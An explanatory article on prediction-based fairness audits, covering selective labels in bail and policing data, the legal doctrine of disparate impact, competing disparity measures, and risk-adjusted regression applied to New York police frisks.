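# Fairness audits that use machine-learned predictions of outcomes: how they misstate group disparities and how to correct them

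## What a prediction-based fairness audit is

A fairness audit is a statistical study of how a decision-maker treated different groups of people. The decisions may be a judge's bail rulings, a bank's loan approvals, a police force's searches or an algorithm's recommendations. Often the auditor wants to know whether equally qualified people from different groups were equally likely to get the favourable decision, not just how often each group got it. The facts that would show who was qualified are usually missing for part of the population. In a prediction-based audit, the auditor fills that gap with estimates from a machine-learning model.

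### The bail case

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) analysed 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants before trial. A bail judge's narrow legal task is to release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct, defined here as missing a court date or being rearrested for a new crime. Judges may therefore have released Black defendants at a rate 7.2 percentage points lower because they held them to a stricter standard, or because a larger share of Black defendants would have missed court or been rearrested. The second explanation does not make the difference innate, since heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, for example, would produce more rearrests. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor needs to compare defendants who would behave alike if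 released.

Court records show how the released defendants behaved, but not how the 27% whom judges detained would have behaved if released, because a person in jail cannot skip a hearing or commit a new offence on the street. Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they are recorded only for people who received a particular past decision. The term comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which pointed out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of the population, because human decision-makers chose them.

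A little notation keeps the pieces apart. It largely follows Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*.

- G is the group, here white or Black.
- X stands for the recorded features, such as the charge and the criminal record.
- D is the past decision that determines whether anyone sees the outcome. D = 1 means that the judge released the defendant.
- Y* is the true outcome: what would happen if the person were released, whether or not anyone ever sees it. Y* = 1 means misconduct.
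- T is the audited decision, the one whose group disparity the auditor wants to measure.

When the auditor is studying the judges themselves, T and D are the same. They differ when the auditor is studying an algorithm that recommends release or detention. T is then the algorithm's recommendation, but D is still the judge's decision, which determined which outcomes were recorded.

The recorded outcome, D × Y*, is 0 for released defendants who behaved well and for all detained defendants, who had no opportunity to misbehave. An auditor who treated every zero as good conduct would therefore assume that no detained defendant would have misbehaved if released.

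Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants from one group, and 21 of those 70 commit misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the 30 in jail would have done the same if released. The judge therefore released 21 of somewhere between 21 and 51 defendants with Y* = 1, a release rate between 41% and 100%. The exact rate is unknown because the data don't include the total number of defendants with Y* = 1. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), a re-analysis of the New York data, makes the general point that the only unknown in an audit of the judges is the misconduct rate each group would have if judges released everyone.

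### Disparate impact

The legal idea behind the comparison is disparate impact, an unjustified adverse effect of a practice on a protected group, regardless of intent. It dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court decided a dispute over jobs at a power station in North Carolina.

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at the plant only in its Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the departments that ran the plant. When the company dropped that policy, it required a high-school diploma for transfer out of Labor. Later that year it began to accept passing scores on two aptitude tests instead. The same rule applied to everyone, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

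The Supreme Court did not dispute the lower courts' finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose, but it still ruled against the company. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on employment discrimination, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and employers must show that their requirements relate to the job. Duke Power had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted good work, and employees without them were doing their jobs satisfactorily.

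The case therefore depends on whether the disparity is justified. Arnold and colleagues read the case law as tying that justification to an objective outcome: productivity in employment, cost or profit in lending, misconduct in bail. The ideal statistical test would then compare how a decision-maker treats members of different groups who have the same potential for that outcome. A disparity between them counts whether it came from prejudice, accurate guesses based on race, or a neutral-looking rule like the diploma requirement. They think such a finding would probably be necessary to win a disparate impact case, but perhaps not sufficient, since a court may also ask whether a less disparate rule would have served as well. The doctrine rests on statutes rather than the Constitution and covers only certain fields. In 2022 they listed employment, housing and possibly any programme with federal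 funding, which would include state and local courts.

A separate doctrine, disparate treatment, requires proof of discriminatory intent.

### Why simpler comparisons fail

The raw gap in release rates does not measure disparate impact. Suppose a judge releases 80% of the defendants who would not commit misconduct and 50% of those who would, regardless of race. If 30% of white and 40% of Black defendants would commit misconduct, the judge releases 71% of white defendants and 68% of Black defendants, a 3-point gap with no disparate impact. The gap is the product of two differences, the 30 points between the judge's release rates for the two types of defendant and the 10 points between the groups' misconduct rates. It is zero only if the judge cannot tell good risks from bad or the groups do not differ in risk. Arnold and colleagues derive the general version of this formula and consider both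 conditions unlikely in practice.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the comparison leaves out something that affects the decision and differs between groups. The usual remedy is a regression that controls for recorded features, but it cannot control for features missing from the data. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) give the example of loan officers who look at applicants' payment history in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. If that history correlates with race and the auditor's data do not contain it, the regression can show discrimination where there is none.

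Controlling for every available variable causes the opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias and illustrated with *Griggs*. An auditor of Duke Power who controlled for having a diploma would have compared Black and white workers with diplomas, and separately those without, and would have found much less disparity in each comparison. But the diploma rule was the practice being challenged, so controlling for diplomas would have hidden the disparity the rule caused. A regression on every recorded feature is a common first test for disparate treatment, where the auditor wants to know if race itself affected the decision, but it is the wrong test for disparate impact.

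Both errors appear in the New York figures. The raw gap of 7.2 points falls to 6.8 when Arnold and colleagues compare only defendants who came before the same court at the same time, and to 5.2 when they also control for the charge, the criminal record and other features. Their most conservative estimate of disparate impact, which uses the rotation of judges to deal with the missing outcomes, is 4.2 points. The 5.2-point gap is fairly close to that, but partly by luck. Adding the same controls to the 4.2-point estimate lowers it by 0.7 points, which is the disparate impact that ran through criminal history and charge. The 5.2-point gap therefore seems to combine an upward error from unrecorded differences in risk with a smaller downward error from the controls. The two errors may not roughly offset each other elsewhere.

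### Which audits need predicted outcomes

Many audits do not use predicted outcomes. To compare selection rates, the auditor needs only each person's group and the decision. Demographic parity, the criterion that these rates be equal, does not involve outcomes, so missing outcomes pose no difficulty for it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) excludes it for that reason.

Experiments with fictitious applicants don't need outcomes either. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, describes the best-known one, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with résumés that were identical except for the name. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Such a study can detect a reaction to the name but not the effect of a diploma rule, because the paired résumés list the same diplomas. The method also can't be used to study bail hearings, because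 the defendants have to be real people.

A third method, the outcome test, uses only the outcomes in the records. The economist Gary Becker proposed that if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, the bank must be holding them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank approves everyone whose chance is at least 90%. Black borrowers will repay more often than white borrowers, 99% versus 95%, even though the bank applied the same standard to everyone.

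An auditor needs predictions to compare decisions among people with the same true outcome, or the same risk of it, when past decisions have hidden some of the outcomes. Such comparisons include error rates, such as the share of harmless defendants in each group whom judges detained. Sometimes the auditor can find out the outcomes without predictions. If software flags harassing comments online, a person can read any comment, flagged or not, and judge whether the software was right. An organisation could also give a random sample of people the favourable decision regardless of their apparent risk and observe the outcomes, but *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that such experiments raise ethical concerns and are rare.

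### The same gap in other fields

Bail is the standard example, but the same problem arises wherever a decision determines which outcomes are later observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found selective labels in studies of medical testing, hiring, student placement, credit, tax and financial auditing, and wildlife conservation. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) observes that in child protection, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are known only for the cases that an agency decided to investigate.

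| Field | Past decision that reveals the outcome (D = 1) | True outcome (Y*) | Who has no recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Release before trial | Missed court date or rearrest | Detained defendants |
| Lending | Loan approved | Default | Refused applicants |
| Medical testing | Test ordered | Disease present | Untested patients |
| Policing | Frisk | Weapon found | People stopped but not frisked |
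| Child protection | Report investigated | Placement in foster care | Families in reports screened out |

One difference between the rows that matters to an auditor is whether the true outcome exists. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, but the auditor can't see which. A refused applicant never had a loan to default on, so Y* describes something that did not happen.

In policing, unlike in the usual case, the decision that reveals the outcome is the one that burdens the person. In the 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011 that Jung and colleagues studied, New York police officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. Controlling for every recorded feature reduces the ratio to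 about 1.2. The legitimate purpose of a frisk is to find weapons, so the auditor wants to compare people who were equally likely to be carrying one, but the officers learned who was carrying a weapon only by frisking.

### Where the model comes in

To fill in the missing outcomes, the auditor trains a model on the cases with D = 1 to predict the outcome from recorded features. For the police stops, Jung and colleagues use gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The auditor then applies the model to everyone, including the people with D = 0, and uses its predictions in place of the true outcomes. Jung and colleagues' version, risk-adjusted regression, compares the groups' decision rates at equal predicted risk.

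Using data on released defendants to predict outcomes for detained ones is a large step. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, a model trained on released defendants estimates the misconduct rate among people with given features whom a judge considered safe enough to release, but the auditor wants the rate among everyone with those features.

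Three kinds of error can affect the reported disparity. Imperfect prediction means that the model's estimates differ from people's true outcomes. This happens even with good data, because recorded features never fully determine what a person does. Selection on unobservables means that past decisions relied on information that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the auditor's data, such as a pedestrian's answers to an officer who was deciding whether to frisk them. Label error means that the recorded outcome differs from the outcome the audit is about, as when the audit is about new crimes but the data record rearrests.

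## Choosing which disparity to estimate

An auditor has to decide which disparity to estimate before judging how far off an estimate is. Researchers who study disparate impact agree that an audit should compare similarly qualified people, but they disagree about what makes two people similar. Some match people on what they would actually do, while others match them on how likely they were to do it, given the information available at the time of the decision. The two comparisons can give very different answers for the same set of decisions.

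### People with the same outcome

The outcome-conditional disparity is the gap in decisions between groups among people with the same true outcome. In the bail case it has two parts: the gap in release rates among defendants who would behave well (Y* = 0), and the gap among those who would commit misconduct (Y* = 1). Arnold and colleagues combine them in a weighted average:

Δ = (1 − m) × [P(T = 1 | white, Y* = 0) − P(T = 1 | Black, Y* = 0)] + m × [P(T = 1 | white, Y* = 1) − P(T = 1 | Black, Y* = 1)]

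T = 1 means release or a recommendation to release. The population mean of Y*, m, is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. A positive Δ is a disparity against Black defendants. With these weights, Δ is the expected gap among defendants whose outcomes are not yet known.

Computer scientists would call the two parts differences in error rates. The release rate among people with Y* = 0 is the true negative rate, and the release rate among people with Y* = 1 is the false negative rate. If both rates are the same in every group, the algorithm satisfies equalized odds, a standard fairness criterion in computer science, and Δ = 0. But Δ can also be 0 when the rates differ between groups, because a gap against Black defendants in one part can cancel a gap against white defendants in the other. An auditor should therefore report both parts as well as the average.

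Some algorithms produce a risk score and leave the decision to someone else. For these, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) regresses the score on group and Y* and takes the coefficient on group as the disparity. The idea is the same, but a positive coefficient now means higher scores, and usually harsher treatment, for the group in question.

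### People with the same risk

A person's risk, R, is the probability that Y* = 1 given the available information. It is the share of people with the same information for whom Y* = 1, so two people with the same R can have different values of Y*. The risk-conditional disparity is the gap P(T = 1 | white, R = r) − P(T = 1 | Black, R = r) at each level of risk r, averaged over the distribution of risk in the population. Jung and colleagues express the gap in log-odds, but percentage points make it easier to compare with Δ.

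R depends on the information used to calculate it. Defendants who all have a 30% risk based on the charge alone may split into a 10% group and a 50% group once the auditor adds their criminal records. With perfect information, every R would be 0 or 1, the same as Y*, so the two disparities would be equal.

If an algorithm recommends release whenever its own score is below a cut-off, two people with the same score always get the same recommendation. An auditor who uses that score as the measure of risk will therefore find a risk-conditional disparity of zero, however bad the score is. The auditor needs a separate and better estimate of risk.

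### One rule, two answers

Suppose there are two kinds of defendant, and a judge can tell them apart without error. Low-risk defendants commit misconduct at a rate of 0.2 and high-risk defendants at a rate of 0.5, whatever their race. Of the white defendants 70% are low-risk, and of the Black defendants 50%. The judge releases every low-risk defendant and detains every high-risk one. With 100 defendants in each group, the numbers are:

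| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk (released), would behave well | 56 | 40 |
| Low-risk (released), would commit misconduct | 14 | 10 |
| High-risk (detained), would behave well | 15 | 25 |
| High-risk (detained), would commit misconduct | 15 | 25 |

The risk-conditional disparity is zero, because race makes no difference to the decision at either level of risk.

Among defendants who would behave well, the judge releases 56 of 71 white defendants (79%) and 40 of 65 Black defendants (62%), a gap of 17 points. Among those who would commit misconduct, the judge releases 14 of 29 white defendants (48%) and 10 of 35 Black defendants (29%), a gap of 20 points. Since 64 of the 200 defendants would commit misconduct, m is 0.32 and the outcome-conditional disparity, Δ, is about 18 points. The raw gap in release rates is 20 points, so by this measure nearly all of it is disparate impact.

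Both figures are correct. The zero means that the judge treats people who look equally risky the same way. But some harmless people look risky, and the judge can't identify them. Among harmless defendants, 25 of the 65 Black defendants and 15 of the 71 white defendants are in the high-risk category. A harmless Black defendant is therefore much more likely than a harmless white defendant to wait for trial in jail, and the 18 points include that difference.

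The judge could bring Δ to zero by releasing about 37% of high-risk Black defendants while still detaining every high-risk white defendant. The risk-conditional disparity would then be about 15 points against white defendants. The new rule would also fail equalized odds. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the release rate would still be 3 points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Δ would be zero because this gap would be offset by a 7-point gap in favor of Black defendants among those who would commit misconduct.

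In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) work through a similar case in which each person's risk is either 10% or 40%, and 30% of one group and 40% of the other are high-risk. They find a Δ of about 10 points when the same rule applies to everyone. When they vary the numbers, Δ is zero only if the two groups have the same mix of risks or if risk predicts the outcome perfectly.

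### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

Becker's outcome test compares outcomes across groups among people who received the favourable decision. It would detect no problem in the two-cell example, because the misconduct rate among released defendants is 20% in both groups. The test is designed to detect different thresholds for different groups, and this judge applies the same threshold to both.

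Comparing borrowers' repayment rates can also suggest a double standard where there is none. Suppose a bank approves every applicant with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and the white applicants it approves all have a 95% chance while the Black applicants it approves all have a 99% chance. The 4-point difference in repayment reflects how far each group's approved applicants are above the threshold, not a difference in thresholds. To detect a double standard, the auditor would need to compare borrowers whom the bank only just approved, but the records give only the average over all borrowers. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A bank that required 90% from white applicants and 97% from Black applicants would have approved the same people, so no statistical test on these applicants could distinguish the two banks.

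The problem also arises when there are more than two kinds of applicant. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, draw smooth distributions of risk for two groups, apply a 50% threshold to both, and get repayment rates of 71% and 64%. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that the problem can also make the outcome test misleading in real data, on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

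One repair, Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test, estimates each group's threshold and distribution of risk together, but Jung and colleagues point out that the answer depends partly on the assumed form of the model, not only on the data. Another is to estimate outcomes at the margin itself, which an auditor can do where cases reach decision-makers more or less at random. According to Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, such tests can reject the claim that a decision-maker ranks people by an accurate prediction of the outcome. But a judge who uses race to make accurate predictions can still pass.

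Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test, which is to infer discrimination against a group only if it has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. Suppose a bank's threshold for Black applicants is no higher than its threshold for white applicants. If Black applicants are the stronger group overall, their approval rate can't be lower, and if they are the weaker group, their repayment rate can't be higher. The test therefore doesn't indicate discrimination in either case.

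The argument assumes that the share of applicants who are Black moves in only one direction as the chance of repayment rises. The loan example violates this condition because some of the applicants with a 50% chance are Black, none of those with a 95% chance are, and all of those with a 99% chance are. If the bank also approved a smaller share of Black applicants, both signs would appear without any double standard. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition roughly held in real data from lending, law schools, bail and policing, although they had to estimate the risks from incomplete records.

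Researchers still use the test in new fields. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) applies it to decisions on papers submitted for peer review, and warns that failing to find discrimination this way is not evidence of equal thresholds. Even a clear positive result would not show how large the disparity is, and this is the main reason to estimate one of the two conditional disparities instead.

### The case for each measure

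The main objection to the outcome-conditional disparity is again infra-marginality. Harmless defendants include both people who looked safe and people who looked dangerous, in proportions that differ between groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates therefore reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same objection and match people on their risk before the decision instead of their outcome after it.

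Grossman and colleagues add the legal argument that a judge who makes the best possible decisions with the available information could face a finding of disparate impact, and could avoid it only by detaining some low-risk people or releasing some high-risk ones. They doubt that courts would want this. They also worry that courts would misread a gap in error rates. Most people can see that a raw gap in detention rates may have an innocent explanation, but it takes some statistics to see that a gap in error rates may have one too.

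The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has suggested using error rates more modestly, as a reason to investigate further. Grossman and colleagues reject that too, arguing that an auditor who suspects over-policing has distorted the groups' risks should study the risks directly.

Defenders of the outcome-conditional disparity reply that it is supposed to count such cases. Suppose heavier policing has given Black defendants longer criminal records than white defendants who would behave the same way. Arnold and colleagues argue that a judge who relies on those records, accurately and without regard to race, still causes a disparate impact. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) make the same point about hiring in *Systemic Discrimination*, where a race-neutral rule can produce different results for equally qualified applicants if police discrimination has affected their criminal records.

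The disagreement is old in labour economics. In 1972 Edmund Phelps proposed comparing workers who gave employers the same signal of productivity, and in 1977 Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain proposed comparing workers who were equally productive. The dispute is over who should bear the burden of poor information. Matching on risk leaves that burden on harmless people who look risky, even if one group has more of them, whereas matching on outcomes counts it as part of the disparity.

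The critics are right that Δ can't distinguish a biased judge from a careful one with poor information. This would be a serious flaw in a test of intent, but disparate impact does not require intent. A court could also ask whether a less disparate rule would have worked as well. In the two-cell example, no such rule exists without better information, because shrinking the 18-point disparity would mean detaining people with a 20% risk or releasing people with a 50% risk.

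The risk-conditional disparity has the opposite weakness, because it depends on which information the auditor has. Lenders who practised redlining refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods and ignored evidence that individual applicants were creditworthy. If the auditor's data include that evidence, the risk estimates will reflect it and the audit will show the disparity. If nobody recorded it, creditworthy applicants from those neighbourhoods will look risky to the auditor too, and the refusals may seem justified.

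In practice, the choice often depends on which data are available. In an audit of human decisions, estimating the outcome-conditional disparity requires only each group's average Y*, which researchers can estimate if cases reach decision-makers at random. The bail studies use this measure, as does *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, by Baron, Doyle and colleagues, which compares foster care placement rates among children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Estimating the risk-conditional disparity requires a risk estimate for every individual, and therefore detailed records. Its main users are Sharad Goel of Harvard and his co-authors, who have applied it to police frisks in New York and to searches in about 1.5 million police stops in California.

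### When the groups' curves cross

Both measures are averages, so they can hide a disparity that changes direction between risk levels. In the same two groups as before, a less consistent judge might release 90% of low-risk white defendants and 80% of low-risk Black defendants, but 30% of high-risk white and 50% of high-risk Black defendants. The gap would be 10 points against Black defendants at low risk and 20 points against white defendants at high risk.

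The average depends on the weights. Weighting by the risks of the whole population, in which 60% of defendants are low-risk, gives a disparity of 2 points against white defendants. Weighting by the risks of white defendants, 70% of whom are low-risk, gives 1 point against Black defendants. Weighting by the risks of Black defendants, 50% of whom are low-risk, gives 5 points against white defendants. An auditor could report any of the three as the risk-conditional disparity, so the choice of weights can change which group appears worse off.

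Jung and colleagues found that the curves for Black and Hispanic pedestrians crossed in the New York police data. Among equally risky pedestrians, officers frisked Hispanic people more often when the risk was low and Black people more often when it was high. If most Hispanic pedestrians had been low-risk and most Black pedestrians high-risk, most members of each group would have been more likely to be frisked than equally risky members of the other. But officers frisked both groups more often than white pedestrians at every level of risk, so for those comparisons any set of weights would give a disparity in the same direction.

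Jung and colleagues knew of no court ruling on which average to use. Until there is one, the safest course is to report the gap at each level of risk alongside the average, and to state which population's risk distribution supplied the weights.

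## Running the audit: predict risk, then compare decisions at equal risk

Risk-adjusted regression is a way to estimate the risk-conditional disparity. Jung and colleagues set out the method in 2019, using the New York police stops as their test case, and revised parts of it before publishing the final version in July 2026. The outline stayed the same:

1. Split the records into two parts. In the first part, take the people with known outcomes, here the pedestrians whom officers frisked, and train a model to predict the outcome from the recorded features.
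2. Use the model to score everyone in the second part, whether or not officers frisked them.
3. In the second part, regress the decision on group and predicted risk, and on nothing else. The difference between the groups' coefficients is the estimated disparity.
4. Work out how much the answer could change if the officers knew things that the records leave out.

Here T and D both refer to the same frisk. T = 1 means an officer frisked the person, so a positive disparity means more frisks. Y* = 1 means the person was carrying a weapon.

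The method avoids included-variable bias because a feature counts only to the extent that it predicts whether someone has a weapon, no matter how strongly officers react to it. Ayres had similarly proposed including doubtful controls but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. That level was hard to determine, but the risk model in effect supplies it.

### Estimating risk

Jung and colleagues trained their model on about one million stops from 2008 and 2009 and measured the disparity on 1.2 million from 2010 and 2011. They used separate stops because a flexible model partly memorises its training cases. If they had measured the disparity on the training stops, the model would have given artificially low risks to frisked people who turned out to be unarmed, but not to people whom officers let go without a frisk, because the training data had no outcomes for them.

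Any prediction method can work in principle. Jung and colleagues used boosted trees in 2019 and a simpler regression in 2026. The scores should be informative, because if everyone had the same predicted risk, the audit would just reproduce the raw gap in frisk rates. They should also be calibrated, so that people with a predicted probability p have the outcome at rate p. Jung and colleagues report that the 2026 model gives a randomly chosen armed person a higher score than a randomly chosen unarmed person 81% of the time. Its predicted weapon rates are close to the actual ones for each race, sex and age band, and across precincts. But these checks cover only frisked people, because no one knows whether the others were armed.

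The auditor also has to decide whether the model may use race. In 2019 Jung and colleagues argued for including group membership whenever it improves prediction. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A model that ignored sex would overestimate women's risk, and the audit would then match women with more dangerous men. Grossman and colleagues point out a problem with including race. Officers may treat race as a sign of danger, which is statistical discrimination and may be illegal under disparate treatment law. If race does predict the outcome a little, a model that includes it will make part of that behaviour appear justified by risk. In New York the choice made almost no difference to the results, but an auditor can only find that out by running the analysis both ways.

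### Comparing decisions

The 2019 version of step 3 is a logistic regression:

log-odds of P(T = 1 | G, R̂) = θ_G + g(R̂)

R̂ is the predicted risk, g is a curve that describes how decisions vary with risk, and θ_G is the coefficient for the group, set to zero for white pedestrians. The odds ratio e^θ_G is the odds of a frisk for that group divided by the odds for equally risky white pedestrians.

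The auditor has to choose the shape of g, and a bad choice can produce a disparity where none exists. Suppose officers frisk only people with at least a 2% risk. White and Black pedestrians are equal in number, and half of each group has a 1% risk. The other half has a 10% risk if white and a 2% risk if Black. Officers therefore frisk half of each group, and race makes no difference at any level of risk. If g is a straight line, it rises too slowly to capture the jump at 2%, because it also has to fit the people at 10%. It predicts too few frisks for Black pedestrians, and the regression attributes the difference to race, giving an estimated disparity of 49 percentage points. Using a separate bin for each level of risk reduces the estimate to zero.

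Bins therefore suit decision-makers who apply a cut-off, a line in the log-odds of risk suits those who respond gradually, and splines (smooth, flexible curves) suit cases in between. Jung and colleagues tried a log-odds line, ten bins and a spline on the police data and got similar answers. In 2026 they switched to a straight line in the probability itself, which gives the disparity in percentage points and makes the sensitivity analysis easier to compute. They also tested this method on 100 synthetic datasets built so that a straight line was the wrong shape. Its estimates were still close to the true disparities, sometimes slightly high and sometimes slightly low.

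The uncertainty calculation has to cover both the risk model and the regression. Standard regression software treats predicted risk as if it were measured, although a different sample of stops would have produced a different risk model. Auditors can account for this by bootstrapping the whole procedure, which means repeatedly resampling the records with replacement, retraining the model, rescoring everyone and rerunning the regression. In their 2019 simulation, Jung and colleagues did this 100 times and set the confidence interval at two standard errors either side of the estimate. The interval reflects only sampling noise, so it does not account for errors that the risk model makes in the same way in every sample.

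### The New York frisks

Frisks suit the method because they have one official purpose, protecting officers from weapons, and a clear result. In 2013, a federal court ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the city's police had carried out stops with racial animus, which is disparate treatment. Jung and colleagues reanalysed the data for disparate impact.

Only 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon. The table compares Black and Hispanic pedestrians with white pedestrians, starting from the raw frisk rates (44% for white, 57% for Black and 58% for Hispanic pedestrians).

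| Comparison | Odds ratio (2019 version) | Gap in percentage points (2026 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frisk rates | about 1.7 | 13 to 14 |
| Controlling for every recorded feature | about 1.2 | 3 to 4 |
| Controlling for predicted risk only | about 2 | about 15 |

Most of the raw gap disappears under the full set of controls, but all of it remains when risk is the only control. The difference comes from features such as "furtive movements", a box that officers could tick on the form for each stop. This feature is correlated with race and predicts weapons poorly, so controlling for it hides part of the disparity. The bias arises even though Jung and colleagues excluded hair and eye colour from the full set of controls as obvious stand-ins for race.

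The risk-adjusted gap is larger than the raw one because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were, on average, the riskier group. The model puts their average risk at 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. In the straight-line version the arithmetic is simple:

adjusted gap = raw gap − slope × (difference in average risk)

The slope is the rise in the frisk rate for each extra point of risk. For Black pedestrians the difference in average risk is −1.2 points, so a change in the gap from 13 to about 15 points implies a slope of somewhat less than 2, which is very flat. The riskiest pedestrians had only about a 10% chance of carrying a weapon, and officers frisked even the least risky more than 40% of the time. Since the frisk rate barely rose with risk, risk could hardly explain the difference between the groups.

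The averages also suggest a possible disparity in stops. If stopped white pedestrians were more often armed, officers may have been stopping Black and Hispanic pedestrians on weaker evidence. This inference is an outcome test, so it has the usual infra-marginality problem, and officers also stop people for reasons other than weapons. An audit of frisks takes the stops as given, so the 15 points don't include any unfairness in who was stopped.

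### Reasons other than risk

The regression treats risk as the only legitimate reason for a frisk. The law allows frisks only for officer safety, but it does not require officers to frisk everyone they lawfully could. A busy precinct might reserve frisks for the riskiest people, or a police chief might argue that frisks deter crime more in some neighbourhoods than in others. If such policies vary with an area's racial make-up, they could explain part of the gap.

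An auditor can control for location as well as risk. In 2019 Jung and colleagues added controls for the precinct and the type of place, such as public housing or the subway. The odds ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians and stayed at about 2.0 for Black pedestrians. In 2026 they instead grouped the city's 76 precincts into three bands by the racial make-up of the people stopped, ran the audit separately in each band, and found broadly similar disparities.

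Each added control needs its own justification, because it can bring back included-variable bias. Controlling for precinct assumes that differences in how officers act across precincts are justified. If commanders ordered more frisks in Black neighbourhoods for no good reason, that control would remove the effect the audit was meant to detect. The safest practice is to report the result controlling for risk alone first, and then show how much each extra control changes it.

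### A test with a known answer

The true disparity in the real stops is unknown, so Jung and colleagues built an artificial population in which they knew it. They fitted one model for the chance of a frisk and another for the chance of a weapon, using the recorded features but not race. They then generated ten million synthetic stops from the two models, with a small random disturbance that moved both chances together. By construction, officers in this population never considered race, but they responded to features that were related to race and only loosely related to weapons, much as Duke Power did when it required diplomas. The true risk-adjusted odds ratios were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians.

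On a sample of 100,000 stops, the regression with every control estimated about the same frisk rate for all three groups. This result correctly showed no disparate treatment but missed nearly all of the disparate impact. Risk-adjusted regression gave almost exactly the true figures.

This is good evidence that steps 1 to 3 work when the records contain almost everything that matters. The simulated officers had almost no information beyond the form, so it provides little evidence about what happens when real officers have more.

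### Testing for an unrecorded confounder

Applying a model trained on frisked people to everyone requires unconfoundedness, the assumption that among people with the same recorded features, past decisions are unrelated to the true outcome. This assumption fails if officers also rely on unrecorded signs that someone is armed (selection on unobservables), because the people they frisk will be armed more often than others with the same recorded features.

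Jung and colleagues' 2019 check adapts a method that Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983. The auditor imagines a single unrecorded yes-or-no feature, U, and assumes that unconfoundedness would hold if the records included it. For example, U might be whether the person gave a suspicious answer to an officer's question. Its influence depends on how common it is, how much it raises the odds of a frisk, and how much it raises the odds that the person has a weapon. The auditor can't estimate these values from the data, but after choosing them can calculate everything else the check needs.

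Suppose officers frisked half of a group of people with identical records and found weapons on 2% of those they frisked. Suppose also that half of the group has U, and that U triples both the odds of being frisked and the odds of having a weapon.

- The frisk rate must be 63% for people with U and 37% for people without it. Those are the only two rates that average 50% and whose odds differ by a factor of three.
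- It follows that 63% of the frisked people have U. To produce weapons on 2% of them, the weapon rate must be about 2.6% with U and 0.9% without.
- Among the people whom officers did not frisk, only 37% have U, so about 1.5% of them are armed. The auditor's model would have put their risk at 2%.

The auditor then makes two copies of every record, one with U and one without, weights them by how common U is, and reruns the regression with the corrected risks. If U is more common in one group than another, the estimated disparity can change.

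Jung and colleagues repeated the calculation over a grid of values. Each effect ranged from no change in the odds to a tripling, and the share of people with U ranged from 0% to 100% and could differ by racial group. They excluded only the perverse case in which U made people more dangerous but officers less likely to frisk them. For every combination, officers still frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally risky white pedestrians, with or without the location controls.

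To test whether allowing for a tripling is enough, Jung and colleagues went back to the synthetic stops and reran the audit without 20 features that help establish the legal basis for a stop, including "fits description" and "changing direction at sight of officer". The range of estimates under a tripling easily covered the true disparity, and even the uncorrected estimates were close to it. A hidden feature can shift the result much only if it is common and related to race, frisks and weapons. "Furtive movements" is only weakly related to weapons, while "suspicious object" predicts them well but is rare.

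### The 2026 sensitivity analysis

By 2026 Jung and colleagues had dropped the imaginary feature. Such methods need many parameters, or assumptions about the form the confounding takes, and particular values are hard to defend to a court or a police department. Their new analysis uses a single number, the average distance between people's estimated and true risks. For any limit on that average, an algorithm finds the largest and smallest possible disparities, ruling out sets of risks that contradict the data on frisked people. A few estimates can be far off as long as the average stays within the limit.

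To choose a realistic value, Jung and colleagues again removed the 20 features, this time from the real data, and measured how much the risk estimates changed. The average change was 0.7 percentage points, or 44% of the overall weapon rate. Large disparities remained for both groups with errors of that size, and even with errors of 50% of the weapon rate.

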